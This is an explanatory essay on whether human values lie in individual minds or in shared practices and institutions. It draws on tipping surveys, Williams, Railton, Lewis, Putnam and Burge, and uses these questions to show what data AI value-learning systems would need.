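# Do human values reside in individual minds or in social practices and institutions?

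## What the question asks and why the answer changes the data

A human value is something that a person or group treats as worth pursuing, protecting or respecting, and that lasts longer than a passing want. Honesty, safety, family and a fair hearing are examples. Philosophers and social scientists have long disagreed about what kind of thing a value is. Some hold that what a person values is a fact about that person's mind or brain. Others hold that it depends partly on shared language, customs, laws, and institutions such as courts and marriage. The dispute now has a practical side because engineers want artificial intelligence (AI) systems to act in line with human values, and many propose that the systems learn those values from data. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asked which data an AI system should draw its conception of values from, and how to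 decide.

The definition above is close to one that Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, take from writing on technology design: "what is important to people in their lives". Values are easy to confuse with preferences and norms. A preference ranks one option above another, and it may express a value, a craving or a habit. A norm is a shared rule or expectation about behaviour, which people can follow without caring about it. Researchers who work on AI seldom make these distinctions. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on the subject from 2016 to 2024 and found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, while 82 per cent used preferences as a proxy for them.

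### How a machine learns values

Value learning means having an AI system infer what people value from data, instead of writing the goals in by hand. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gave an early argument for it. An engineer who tells a very capable machine to cure cancer has not told it to refrain from stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments, and nobody can foresee every prohibition such a machine would need. Writing a rule for recognising a cat in a video is about as hopeless, yet a program can learn to do so from labelled examples. Soares suggested that values might be learned indirectly in the same way.

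The procedure starts with data, such as a record of what people buy. The designer adds a model of how the data relate to values, which is an assumption about how people's values lead to their actions. The data and the model together yield an inferred target, typically a function that scores every outcome, and the system then tries to bring about outcomes that score well.

What a system infers about people's values from their behavior depends on its model of how they choose. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, imagines a shopper, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies off the shelf. If the model assumes only that people pick what they want, Ben wants anchovies. But he may want tuna and have mistaken the can. The system can tell which explanation is right only if it knows something more, for instance that Ben hates anchovies. Social pressure can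 also make choices hard to interpret. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that someone who puts career before relationships leaves the same record whether the reason is ambition or outside pressure. A designer who wants to account for such pressure has to include it in the model, and then needs data about the pressure as well as the person.

Chatbot developers already use two kinds of human data. The first is text, from which a model learns to predict how an unfinished piece of writing continues. The second is ratings of the model's answers by people (and increasingly by other AI models), which developers use to adjust the model towards highly rated answers. Because the text is the collective work of many people and the ratings are individual judgements, a developer can draw on both sides of the philosophical dispute without taking a position in it.

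### What a value consists in, what caused it, and what reveals it

The question of where values reside conflates three others: what it is for a person to have a value (constitution), what produced the value (causation), and what would show an observer that the person has it (evidence). A banknote illustrates the difference. A printing press produced it, and a watermark is evidence that it is genuine, but its being money consists in its standing with a central bank and with the people who accept it.

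A diner finishes a meal in a town she will never visit again and leaves a 16 per cent tip. The service is over, so the money buys her nothing. The receipt would be the same whether she was being generous to the waiter, following the custom of tipping, or avoiding a disapproving look.

Diners give several reasons for tipping when asked, so their answers do not single out one explanation. In *Tipping Motivations and Behavior in the US and Israel*, Azar (2010) asked 118 American students to tick all the reasons that applied to them from a list of seven. They ticked 3.4 on average. The most common was the social norm (84.7 per cent), followed by gratitude (67.8), the waiter's dependence on tips (66.9), guilt at not tipping (60.2) and embarrassment (44.1). Among 241 young Israelis, gratitude was the most common reason, at 68.9 per cent, and only 13.3 per cent ticked guilt. The motives also overlap.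 Azar, in *Tipping*, links the norm's force to social disapproval and the embarrassment and guilt that go with it, and a person can feel guilt when nobody is watching.

What the diner values depends on which explanation is true. If she is generous, she values the waiter's welfare, and an individualist will say that this consists in a lasting attitude of hers. If she is following custom, she values doing things properly. That attitude is still hers, but it is directed at a practice, and she could not have it if the practice didn't exist. If she is afraid, she may not value tipping at all. She values her standing in other people's eyes and tips to keep it. Even if she is generous, the money she leaves on the table counts as thanks only because there is a custom of tipping. Without one, the waiter might think she had forgotten her change and try to return it.

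A diner may be sincerely generous because she grew up where everyone tips. Azar's American respondents proposed 16.4 per cent on average and the Israelis 12.8, close to the customary 15 and 12 per cent in the two countries, which suggests that custom shapes the amount even for people who report gratitude. Attitudes may also shape custom. Tel Aviv University's *Why Do We Tip?* describes a mathematical model by Ran Snitkovsky and Laurens Debo in which "appreciators" tip according to how much they value the service and "conformists" aim for the average. The appreciators pull the average up and the conformists follow it, which may help explain why American tips rose from around 10 per cent a few decades ago to nearly 20. The model is theoretical and does not measure how many diners are of each type, but it shows how private attitudes could create a custom that then governs people who lack those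 attitudes.

The evidence is also hard to interpret, because service quality seems to affect what people say they would tip much more than what they actually leave. Azar's American students said they would leave 8.7 per cent for poor service and 24.5 per cent for excellent service. Tufts Now (2024) reports that, according to a survey article on the economics of tipping, service quality accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in what people leave. Azar called the gap between the two methods puzzling. Perhaps diners misjudge themselves, or perhaps real service varies less than the service they imagine. Having company made almost no difference in Azar's survey. Americans who imagined dining alone proposed 16.4 per cent, and those who imagined dining with a friend proposed 16.3. This is slight evidence against the idea that people tip because they fear a companion's opinion, but hardly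 any evidence against fear of the waiter's opinion, since the waiter is present in both versions.

A system trained only on receipts might predict tips very well without having learned what any diner values. This would matter if restaurants replaced tips with a fixed service charge. Azar observes that diners who tip to escape guilt or embarrassment would lose nothing, whereas diners who tip to show gratitude would lose a way of showing it. An AI system advising on the change would need to distinguish between these diners, and it could not do so from the old receipts.

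### Why one answer does not settle the others

The diner's gratitude might be wholly a state of her brain and still be easiest to identify through public language. If she tells a friend that the waiter was kind to her father, the friend can distinguish gratitude from embarrassment, which the money alone cannot show. The friend can do this because they share a language. Conversely, nobody can value being a faithful spouse without an institution of marriage, but a spouse's daily conduct may reveal that value better than marriage law does.

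"Reside" also blurs the difference between where a thing is and what makes it the thing it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* illustrates this difference with sunburn. A mark on the skin is sunburn only if the sun's radiation produced it, so whether it is sunburn depends on something outside the body, even though the burn is on the skin. Content externalism, whose best-known arguments come from Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge, similarly holds that what thoughts and desires are about depends partly on things outside the thinker's head. A desire could be in someone's head, yet a shared practice could be what makes it a desire for *justice*.

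What values consist of still affects the choice of data, even if it does not dictate that choice. Edelman and colleagues note that a researcher could ask a person to make endless comparisons, so choosing among them already requires some theory of what values are. For example, to find out whether someone values integrity, a researcher has to know that a conflict between truth and kindness would test it.

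Causes also matter to the choice of data because whatever formed a value may continue to change it. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model how norms might develop in populations that often use AI, and warn of "value lock-in" when systems do not adapt as people's values change. Systems based on brain data and systems based on law books both face this risk.

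None of these data can settle what an AI system ought to do. Gabriel argues that what people do and believe cannot establish this by itself, because people can be mistaken. Even a perfect record of a cruel society's values would not show that an AI system should act on them.

### The individualist and social views

The individualist view is that facts about values are facts about individual minds or brains. De Font-Reaulx adopts it ("I take values to be psychological facts") and represents each value as an outcome paired with a number for how the person would judge it. In the strong form of this view, other people matter only as one more influence on the mind, and the best data come from as close to the individual as possible. The moderate form also places values in individuals, but gives society a large part in producing them and in explaining what people do. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016)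 leans toward the moderate form. It starts from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's principle that machines should learn human values by observing human choices, and adds that a culture's values reflect the development of society as well as innate features of the mind.

The social view is that facts about values depend partly on shared language, practices, norms or institutions. In moderate versions, individuals still have values of their own. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls values "inherently social notions" and formally models a society that broadly shares an understanding of what serves each value, while different groups hold different value systems. In the strong version, values belong primarily to practices and institutions, and people have them by taking part. A court could then be committed to fair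 hearings even if every judge had privately stopped caring about them.

The moderate views differ in substance, though they can look like the same view in different words. Suppose two people had identical brains but lived under different customs. An individualist of either kind must say that they have the same values, though a moderate would add that different societies would hardly ever produce two such brains. A defender of the social view can say that their values differ.

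AI research tends to focus on the individual. Gabriel and Ghazavi observed that most technical discussion is about one person and one machine, and Smart and colleagues judged that most of the 94 papers they reviewed took an individual approach. The second finding is uncertain because the annotators agreed on this question only about 61 per cent of the time, little better than chance.

The philosophical literature calls the individualist view "internalism" and the social view a kind of "externalism". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* uses "internalism" and "individualism" interchangeably for the claim that a person's mental states depend only on that person's intrinsic properties. In ethics, "internalism" means other things. Sawyer (2014), in *Minds and Morals*, separates the debate about the content of thought from two debates about morality. One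 is about whether sincerely judging an act to be right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. The other is about whether a person's reasons for acting must connect with what already motivates that person. Someone could hold that values are brain states and still think a person can judge tipping right without feeling any motivation to tip.

Each view tends to make its holders trust some data more than others and worry about a particular kind of error. But a strong individualist may still have good reason to listen to what people say, as the diner's remark to her friend shows.

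| View | Data it favours | Mistake its holders fear most |
|---|---|---|
| Strong individualist | Brain measurements, and choices made in private | Taking custom or pressure for what the person cares about |
| Moderate individualist | Choices, ratings and people's own accounts, read with knowledge of their circumstances | Taking the values of a group for the values of each member |
| Moderate social | Language in use and working norms, alongside what individuals say and do | Recording a choice and missing what it meant where the person made it |
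| Strong social | Established practices, law and the records of institutions | Taking a sum of private wants for what a community holds worth protecting |

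## Testing the case for individual minds

The oldest support for the individualist view is that values make people do things. Someone who values honesty will sometimes hand back the extra change when a cashier miscounts. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, remarks that nobody would believe a person who professed to value honesty but never felt inclined to be honest, even when it was easy. The individualist builds an argument on this:

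1. What a person values helps to explain what that person does.
2. Only something that motivates a person can explain what he or she intentionally does.
3. Valuing something must therefore consist, at least partly, in a motivating state of the person who values it.

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume denied that reason alone can give anyone a motive. Bernard Williams built on this idea in *Internal and external reasons* (1979), arguing that a person has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve some element of that person's "subjective motivational set". The set contains desires, loyalties, emotional reactions, long-term projects and dispositions to judge things good or bad. Williams was writing about reasons for action, but his point also applies to values, since the set includes much of what people ordinarily call values.

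Williams's main example is Owen Wingrave, the hero of a Henry James story. Owen's family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. Williams argued that the family tradition cannot by itself explain anything Owen does, even if he enlists, because the tradition was already there while he was refusing. If he enlists for the sake of family honour, the explanation is that Owen has changed and now sees family honour as a reason. A man who sees it that way is already disposed to act, approve and feel accordingly.

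This shows that Owen's motive must be in Owen, but not that everything that makes it that particular motive must be in him too. He could not have been moved by a tradition of military honour if armies had never existed. An individualist can reply that the same brain state would send Owen through the same door whatever the customs around him. But in a country without an army, going through that door would not be enlisting. The reply explains how Owen's body moved, but it remains in dispute whether a brain state alone can explain his enlisting, which is what needed explaining.

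Railton discusses Hume's "sensible knave", who cheats and steals whenever it suits him. The knave understands justice perfectly well. He can tell just people from those who only seem just, and he takes the difference into account in his schemes. He will agree that his attitude is unjust and ask why that should matter to him. His case favours the individualist, because he has the shared concept of justice but lacks the concern for it. A system that inferred his values from the way he talks about justice would attribute to him a concern he does not have.

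Not every urge gives a person a reason. Williams imagined someone who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix tonic with petrol that he believes is gin. He thinks he has a reason to drink the mixture, but he doesn't. The motives that matter are therefore those a person would still have after correcting false beliefs. But deliberation can also change desires. Imagination can create or remove them, other people's persuasion can help, and there is no fixed boundary between rational thought and conversion. This raises the question of what makes some of these changes sound and others not, and *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* attacks the theory on this point. Williams thought a good theory should preserve the vagueness. That is reasonable for a theory of how people think, but a designer who wants a machine to work out what Owen would want on reflection has to decide how much reflection to simulate,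 and what kind.

### What people would want under good conditions

Lonnie, a traveller in Railton's paper, feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He does not know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Cases like his suggest another argument for the individualist view:

1. Desires often rest on ignorance or confusion, so wanting a thing does not make it valuable.
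2. The way to correct a desire is to ask how the same person would respond with better knowledge and a clearer head.
3. What is valuable therefore depends on how individuals would respond under good conditions.

Lewis (1999) proposed in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, that something is a value exactly when we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes she didn't desires it without valuing it. Conditions are ideal when a person imagines the thing as fully and vividly as possible. On this account, facts about value are facts about human psychology.

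Railton's version concerns what is good for a person, A. A+ is A with perfect powers of reasoning and imagination and complete knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ had to step into A's place. In Railton's example, Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids. A+ must imagine being in A's place because what he wants for himself would be a poor guide. He already has complete knowledge and no wish to learn, whereas A may badly need information.

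This account is less individualist than it looks. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about him and his surroundings, including which drinks he can get and what they do. Railton says outright that a person's interests in this sense depend on natural and social facts. Different things could be good for two travellers with identical brains because they are in different towns. A strong individualist can fairly answer that a person's good is different from a person's values, but then can't use Railton's account to support the claim that values are in the head.

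The phrase "good conditions" can also bring in standards that did not come from the person. *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith 1989), a contribution to the symposium in which Lewis's paper first appeared, brings them in openly. For Smith, an act is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating in accordance with principles of reason that correspond to moral principles. One candidate principle is that if someone is in pain and you can relieve it, doing so is to that extent desirable. If this principle is valid, a well-informed man who feels nothing at another person's pain is reasoning badly, and the principle, rather than his actual psychology, determines what he would want. Lewis objected in his own paper that it would not help to "juggle terms" by classing a disposition to value the right things as a part of rationality.

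Lewis and Railton can reply by allowing only information, imagination and ordinary logic into the good conditions, so that no moral principle enters by definition. But then there may be no definite answer to what a person would desire under those conditions. In a footnote, Railton offers two grounds for hoping that A+ would have definite desires, and attaches a "big if" to each. One assumes that the order in which a person learns things makes no difference in the end. The other assumes that a description of A+ could fix all of A+'s beliefs, which Railton says is possible only "given a choice of language". The first assumption is open to doubt, because a juror's verdict may depend on whether the juror hears the defence or the prosecution first. The second depends on a choice of language, which nobody makes alone.

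An individualist could instead let each person set the conditions under which their own judgement should be trusted. A woman may trust her judgement most when she is rested and has talked a matter over with her sister. But she has to be in some condition when she says so, and someone has to decide whether that condition was good enough. The individualist can accept what she endorses without asking further, so the objection does not refute individualism. It does show that the decision to stop there relies on a standard of good judgement, which data about her cannot supply on their own.

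Lewis also asked who "we" are in his definition. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, reads him as broadly holding that what a person correctly calls good depends on that person's attitudes. On this reading, two people who would respond differently under ideal conditions can both be right. If "we" means everyone, a thing is a value only when everyone would respond alike. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, considers what to say if people's responses do not converge. A defender of the social view might propose that "we" are the people who share a practice. The definition allows any of these readings, so it does not by itself establish that the individual is the right unit.

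### The lone abolitionist

In the 1730s Benjamin Lay, a Quaker in Pennsylvania, denounced fellow Quakers who owned slaves, and in 1738 the Quakers disowned him. He was not the first colonist to object to slavery, but the law permitted it, economic interests favoured it and leading Quakers practised it. Lay nonetheless valued the freedom of people whom these institutions treated as property. If the practices around a person determined that person's values, Lay could not have done so. Individualists conclude that values belong to people, who may hold them against every institution they know.

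Lay, however, appealed to a religion that his opponents also professed and asked them to live up to it. In the title of his book he called slave-keepers "apostates", meaning people who had deserted their faith. A defender of the social view can therefore say that Lay's value came from the religious practice he attacked, because Christian teaching contained standards that Christian slaveholders failed to meet. On this account, a dissenter depends on shared concepts and rejects only the conclusions that other people reach with them.

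The individualist has a good answer to part of this. Lay's opponents read the same Bible and drew the opposite conclusion, so the vocabulary they shared with him cannot explain why he disagreed with them. Something about Lay himself has to explain it. He cared about justice, unlike Hume's knave, who only speaks its language fluently.

The argument is strong against any view that identifies a person's values with what the surrounding institutions currently approve. It does not refute the moderate social view, since a shared vocabulary may be necessary for a value without being enough to produce it. Lay's case also matters for choosing data. A system trained on colonial statutes would miss his view, while one that surveyed every colonist would record it but could still let the majority outvote it. Collecting data from individuals therefore protects a dissenter only if the method of combining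 the data does too.

### Whether institutions matter only through people

When a government abolishes a court, the clerks and litigants may suffer, but the court does not. Many people think this settles the question in the individualist's favour. They argue that things matter only if they matter to someone who can feel or care. Institutions can do neither, so they matter only through people, and values therefore reside in people.

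Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a biological reason for tying value to living things. Organisms have to keep themselves going despite constant threats, and the difference between good and bad begins with what helps or hinders them. A thirsty animal, for example, will travel far to find water, whereas a river in a drought does nothing to refill itself. A church also keeps itself going, but it does so through people who recruit members, repair its buildings and resist its rivals. If they all stopped caring, the church would soon come to an end.

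The problem is the argument's last step, which moves from whose welfare counts to what values consist in. Even if only people's welfare counts, it might be impossible to value a fair hearing without courts or something like them. People also value institutions for more than the feelings they produce. A speaker of a dying language may want it to outlive her, knowing that she won't be there to enjoy it. The wish is still hers, as the individualist will say, but she is wishing for the language to survive, which is not a state of anybody's mind.

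The argument is better as a moral limit than as a theory of what values are. It gives a designer a reason not to treat a statute or a company as having interests that compete with those of the people it affects, but no reason to ignore statutes as information about what those people value.

### Two early programmes in AI alignment

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, proposed "coherent extrapolated volition" as a goal for a very powerful machine. The proposal closely resembles Railton's idealised adviser. In his example, a man named Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this should see that Fred really wants box B. Yudkowsky extended this idea to all of humanity. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish to be, and it would act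 where those extrapolated wishes agree.

The proposal addressed the difficulty about who "we" are by keeping the machine from acting where people would still disagree. It was also not purely individualist, because the imagined people were to have "grown up farther together", and simulating each person alone would not meet that condition. The designer would have to specify how these people had lived together, and the result might depend heavily on that choice.

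Yudkowsky gave no procedure for calculating any of this. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an essay posted on a forum for alignment researchers in late 2025, questions whether the process would settle on one answer, or on any. It adds that Yudkowsky apparently thought the idea obsolete almost as soon as he published it, and that no replacement has won wide acceptance. In later writing, Yudkowsky treated the idea as something to attempt once people could reliably align advanced AI, not as a goal for the first such systems. Researchers now use it mainly as a point of reference when explaining other proposals.

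In his 2019 research agenda, Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, set out to turn one individual's preferences into a utility function, which gives every outcome a score. He and Sören Mindermann had already argued that behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish what people want from their mistakes in pursuing it, so he looked for preferences in people's thoughts. When someone imagines insulting a colleague and feels that it would be worse than keeping quiet, they are comparing two situations that differ in one respect. Armstrong called such comparisons partial preferences. He planned to collect them, weight them by how strongly the person holds them, and combine them into one function. Preferences about preferences, such as a wish to be less jealous, would adjust the weights.

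That last step is a serious attempt to deal with the problem of good conditions, since it relies on the person's own standards for as much of the correction as possible. The designer still influences the result, because someone has to choose how to measure strength and what to do when a person's standards conflict. Armstrong accepted that no result was uniquely correct and aimed for an adequate one.

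A single function may also be the wrong thing to look for. According to Heylighen, evolution gave organisms many partly independent mechanisms for rejecting bad options before they do harm. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that may be poisonous. In humans the mechanisms also include learned associations, beliefs and social norms, and they never combine into one score. If this is right, a designer who wrote a utility function for a person would be constructing it, not finding it in the brain. Nolan finds a related tension in Lewis's philosophy. Lewis thought that a rational agent maximises expected value, but he also thought of morality in terms of honour, loyalty and affection, and it is hard to see how a person who acts from loyalty is maximising anything of moral value.

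The agenda was not carried out. By 2022 Armstrong had co-founded a company, Aligned AI, to work on how a system should extend its learned goals to unfamiliar situations. Today's chatbot developers follow neither programme. They train their systems on pooled text and ratings without trying to extrapolate anyone's considered wishes.

### Evolved intuitions and what they leave undecided

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes to define "human values" as the evolved adaptations that shape which outcomes people prefer. Some serve the individual and close kin, while others, such as a sense of fairness, help people live in groups larger than a family. The essay counts truth, honesty, a limited freedom, and a liking for flowers and parks among human values. It concedes that much of current evolutionary psychology consists of plausible stories that are hard to test. It aims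 to tell a machine what to investigate, and the machine would have to do most of the investigating.

This is a moderate form of individualism. The values are in each person's brain, and people agree to the extent that they have inherited the same machinery. But according to the essay, this machinery yields only an approximate partial ordering, not a utility function. The ordering ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others unranked. A utility function *u* fits it if *u*(*a*) is greater than *u*(*b*) whenever the person's intuitions rank *a* above *b*. Very different functions can fit the same ordering.

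Suppose there are three possible futures. In one everybody dies. In another people have a great deal of personal liberty and weak communities, and in the third they have strong communities and less liberty. Nearly everyone's intuitions put extinction last, but they may not rank the other two. All three of these made-up functions fit:

| Future | Function A | Function B | Function C |
|---|---|---|---|
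| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| More liberty | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Stronger communities | 1 | 2 | 100 |

A machine using function A would bring about the future with more liberty, and a machine using B or C would bring about the one with stronger communities. B and C rank the futures identically but can lead to different choices when there is risk. Suppose the machine can have the liberty future for certain, or take a gamble that leads to strong communities with probability *p* and to extinction otherwise. If it maximises expected utility, it will gamble whenever *p* × *u*(stronger communities) is greater than *u*(more liberty). With B, *p* must exceed 0.5, but with C it need only exceed 0.01, so a machine using C would accept an almost 99 per cent chance of extinction.

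To prevent this, the essay recommends making survival a hard constraint within which the machine pursues its other goals. That rules out the reckless gamble, but it does not help to choose between liberty and community. The essay acknowledges that societies differ on such questions while remaining compatible with human moral intuitions, and it treats the differences as open design choices. Political parties and constitutions disagree on those choices.

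It is also unclear whose interests the evolved intuitions would protect. According to the essay, fairness applies to all members of a society, and worldwide trade has made humanity one society. A commenter replied that concern for everyone is "a late and strange development" and that evolution would more naturally support loyalty to one's tribe, and added that ambition and the will to dominate are human values too. Most people would prefer a machine to learn fairness but not domination, but both may have evolved, so their origin cannot be the reason for choosing between them.

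The theory also leaves open what to do about evolved tastes that now harm people, such as the taste for sugar. The essay's answer is to ask, at least up to a point, what people would want if they knew more and were closer to who they wish to be. This brings back a limited form of Yudkowsky's extrapolation and the question of which conditions are good ones.

Evolutionary accounts explain what produced people's values, but they do not settle what those values consist in. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that evolution's deep influence on values counts against believing in evaluative truths that hold regardless of anyone's attitudes. If she is right, values depend on minds, but they might still depend on minds that share a practice. Alignment researchers also disagree about how much of the content of values is inherited. One side of the forum exchange *Could you clarify what you mean by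 values not being “hack after evolutionary hack”?* holds that values arise mostly through learning from simple signals and less through complicated genetic machinery.

The evolutionary proposal can account for some of this, but only by becoming less individualistic. A reply to a comment on the essay raises the possibility that people who grow up in a society that seems to be in danger care more about social cohesion for the rest of their lives. If that tendency is an adaptation, the definition of human values would have to include it as a conditional. A machine could then apply the definition to a particular person only if it knew what kind of society she grew up in.

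## Testing the case for shared language and practices

Owen Wingrave's motive for enlisting had to be in him, but something outside him may have made it a motive to *enlist*. Content externalism uses this possibility to argue for the social view. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam began the argument in his essay *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), and his compatriot Tyler Burge extended it to thoughts and desires later in the 1970s.

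### From water to elm trees

Putnam attacked two assumptions that he found throughout earlier theories of meaning:

1. Knowing what a word means is a matter of being in a certain psychological state.
2. The meaning of a word determines which things the word is true of.

Together they imply that two people in the same psychological state must be talking about the same things when they use a word. Putnam meant states that require nothing to exist except the person in them. Being jealous of a friend's fondness for a rival would not qualify, because it requires the friend and the rival to exist too.

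He then imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers, which its people call "water", is a different compound, XYZ. In 1750, before anybody knew the chemistry, a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had the same feelings and the same words running through their heads. Yet the man on Earth was talking about H2O and his double about XYZ, so the two assumptions cannot both be true.

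The water example alone does not support the social view. The difference between the two men comes from chemistry, and in 1750 neither planet had experts for others to rely on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* also points out a flaw in the example. The men could not be exact doubles, because the human body is mostly water.

Putnam argued that what a speaker means by a word can depend on other people. He said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two were the same. He still meant elms when he said "elm", because he relied on other English speakers who could tell the trees apart. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. Similarly, a bride may care very much that her ring is real gold without knowing how to test it.

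Putnam compared words that depend on experts to a steamship, which needs a crew, rather than a hammer, which one person can use alone. He thought "chair" didn't depend on experts at all. Value words probably vary in the same way. Nearly everyone can recognise kindness in ordinary cases, but lawyers, doctors and officials know better than most people who care about "negligence", "due process" and "consent" when those words apply.

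Putnam was writing about words, and Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, applied the idea to thoughts. A patient has many true beliefs about arthritis, but he also fears that it has spread to his thigh. When his doctor tells him that arthritis affects only the joints, he accepts the correction. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history, sensations and inner monologue, in a community where doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to other rheumatoid complaints. Burge argues that in this community the man has no thoughts about arthritis, since no word he knows means arthritis. His fear is about some wider condition and may be correct, though nothing inside him accounts for the difference in what he thinks.

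Burge also used examples about sofas and contracts. These matter more for a theory of values than his arthritis example, because people decide what counts as a contract, and it has no hidden nature for science to discover.

### Two women who want consent respected

Vera and Thea live in different countries and have identical brains. Both want hospitals to respect patients' consent. They know that a patient who understands an examination and says yes has consented, and that one who says no has not. They also believe that a patient who hears the doctor's explanation and says nothing has consented.

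In Vera's country this last belief is a mistake. Doctors and lawyers there use "consent" only for active agreement, and dictionaries define it that way. If a nurse told Vera so, she would accept the correction, as Burge's patient did. In Thea's country the word also covers silence after a proper explanation, so Thea is right. Nobody has yet told either woman whether she is right, and so far the two have had the same experiences, said the same words and made the same choices.

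If Burge is right, the two women want different things. Three patients show where their desires come apart:

| What happens | Vera's desire | Thea's desire |
|---|---|---|
| The patient agrees, and the doctor examines her | Fulfilled | Fulfilled |
| The patient refuses, and the doctor examines her anyway | Frustrated | Frustrated |
| The patient says nothing, and the doctor examines her | Frustrated, though Vera does not realise it | Fulfilled |

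A brain scan would not reveal the difference in the last row. Suppose a decoder takes a complete scan of someone's brain and works out what would fulfil that person's desire. Vera's and Thea's scans are identical, so the decoder must give the same answer for both women, and it will be wrong about at least one of them. Adding everything they have ever said, chosen or rated would not help, since those records are identical too. To tell the desires apart, the decoder needs data about other people, such as how doctors in each country use the word.

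A designer can make the same kind of mistake with real people by training a system in one community and using it in another. A system that learned what "consent" covers from clinics in Thea's country would approve examinations that go against what Vera wants.

None of this means that Vera's desire itself is outside her head. Putnam wrote that "'meanings' just ain't in the head", but this is misleading, according to a review of Burge's *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. On the review's reading of Burge, meanings are in the head, but which meanings they are depends partly on what is outside it, just as a burn on the skin is a sunburn only if the sun caused it.

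### What an individualist can reply

An individualist may deny that Vera ever wanted respect for consent as her compatriots understand it. The philosopher Tim Crane answered Burge this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Crane holds that Burge's patient has the same concept in both communities, because he has the same dispositions in both, and that he merely uses the wrong word for it at home. By this reasoning, Vera and Thea both want respect for what Thea's country calls consent.

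A good test is how Vera would respond to the nurse's correction. If she said, "Then that patient should not have been examined," she would think she had been wrong about something she had cared about all along, and Burge's account would fit. If she said, "Call it what you like, silence is good enough for me," Crane's account would fit better. People readily defer to a doctor about joints, but they often argue back about value terms, and a dictionary definition rarely settles a quarrel about fairness. Burge's argument therefore applies only to the extent that people are willing to be corrected, which varies from person to person and from word to word. The individualist can rightly point out that this willingness is in Vera's head, but what the nurse would tell her is not.

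Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised another difficulty in the early 1990s with a story about a Moral Twin Earth, whose people apply "right" and "good" to actions on a different basis from ours. They argued that we would see ourselves as disagreeing with these people about what is right. An Earth chemist and a Twin Earth chemist, by contrast, would discover that they had been using "water" for different liquids. If Vera and Thea met and argued about the silent patient, they too might feel they were disagreeing about the same thing. A defender of Burge can answer that they share a general idea of proper permission and that their communities attach different conditions to it. This seems right for "consent", but it limits the argument to specific terms, where community usage plausibly fixes the detailed conditions. The case is much weaker for "good" and "right".

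Many individualists accept that Vera and Thea want different things but insist that the two also have something in common. They call it narrow content, meaning content that depends only on what is inside the person. Jerry Fodor proposed that narrow content is a function that takes a person's surroundings as input and gives ordinary content as output. If *f* is the function that the two women share, then:

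*f*(Vera's country) = doctors examine only patients who have actively agreed

*f*(Thea's country) = doctors examine only patients who have heard the explanation and not objected

Robert Stalnaker and Ned Block objected that such a function, *f*, is not really content, because nothing counts as fulfilling or frustrating it until someone specifies the surroundings. Fodor himself later gave up the idea that narrow content matters for psychology. A designer need not settle the dispute, because a scan could at best reveal *f*, and no system can act on *f* without knowing which country the person lives in.

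Perhaps the women instead share a description, and each wants hospitals to respect whatever doctors around here call "consent". But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes about similar proposals that the words in the description may themselves depend on the speaker's surroundings, and "doctor" probably does. The description also misstates what Vera values. She values consent itself, and relies on other people to know exactly what it requires. If doctors began to use "consent" for signatures they had obtained by threats, she would not want hospitals to respect those signatures.

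Fodor had also argued that only narrow content can explain behaviour, because causes act locally. An astronaut who lifts a heavy weight on the Moon is no stronger than a person who fails to lift it on Earth, and by the same reasoning Vera and Thea have the same powers to act wherever they are. Burge replied that scientists often classify causes by their normal surroundings. They would distinguish a heart from an organ that pumps waste, even if a surgeon could successfully swap the two. Timothy Williamson added that ordinary content helps to explain what people do later, since most action involves dealing with the surroundings. If both women volunteer at a hospital for a year, Vera will probably hear about her mistake and start to object when doctors examine silent patients, whereas Thea will not. Every step will have a local cause in somebody's brain, but nobody could predict the difference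 from Vera's and Thea's brains alone.

Externalism has an odd consequence for people who move. Burge discussed what is now called slow switching, in which the man from Earth settles on Twin Earth and gradually comes to mean XYZ by "water" without noticing. Suppose that Vera emigrates to Thea's country and nobody there ever discusses silent patients with her. After many years her desire might be about consent in the local sense, although she never changed her mind. Some philosophers treat this as a reason to doubt externalism, because people seem to know what they think without investigating their surroundings. A designer faces the awkward possibility that a person's values could change while every measurement of that person stayed the same. It would be reasonable to ask Vera about silent patients before assuming that she now wants what her neighbours want.

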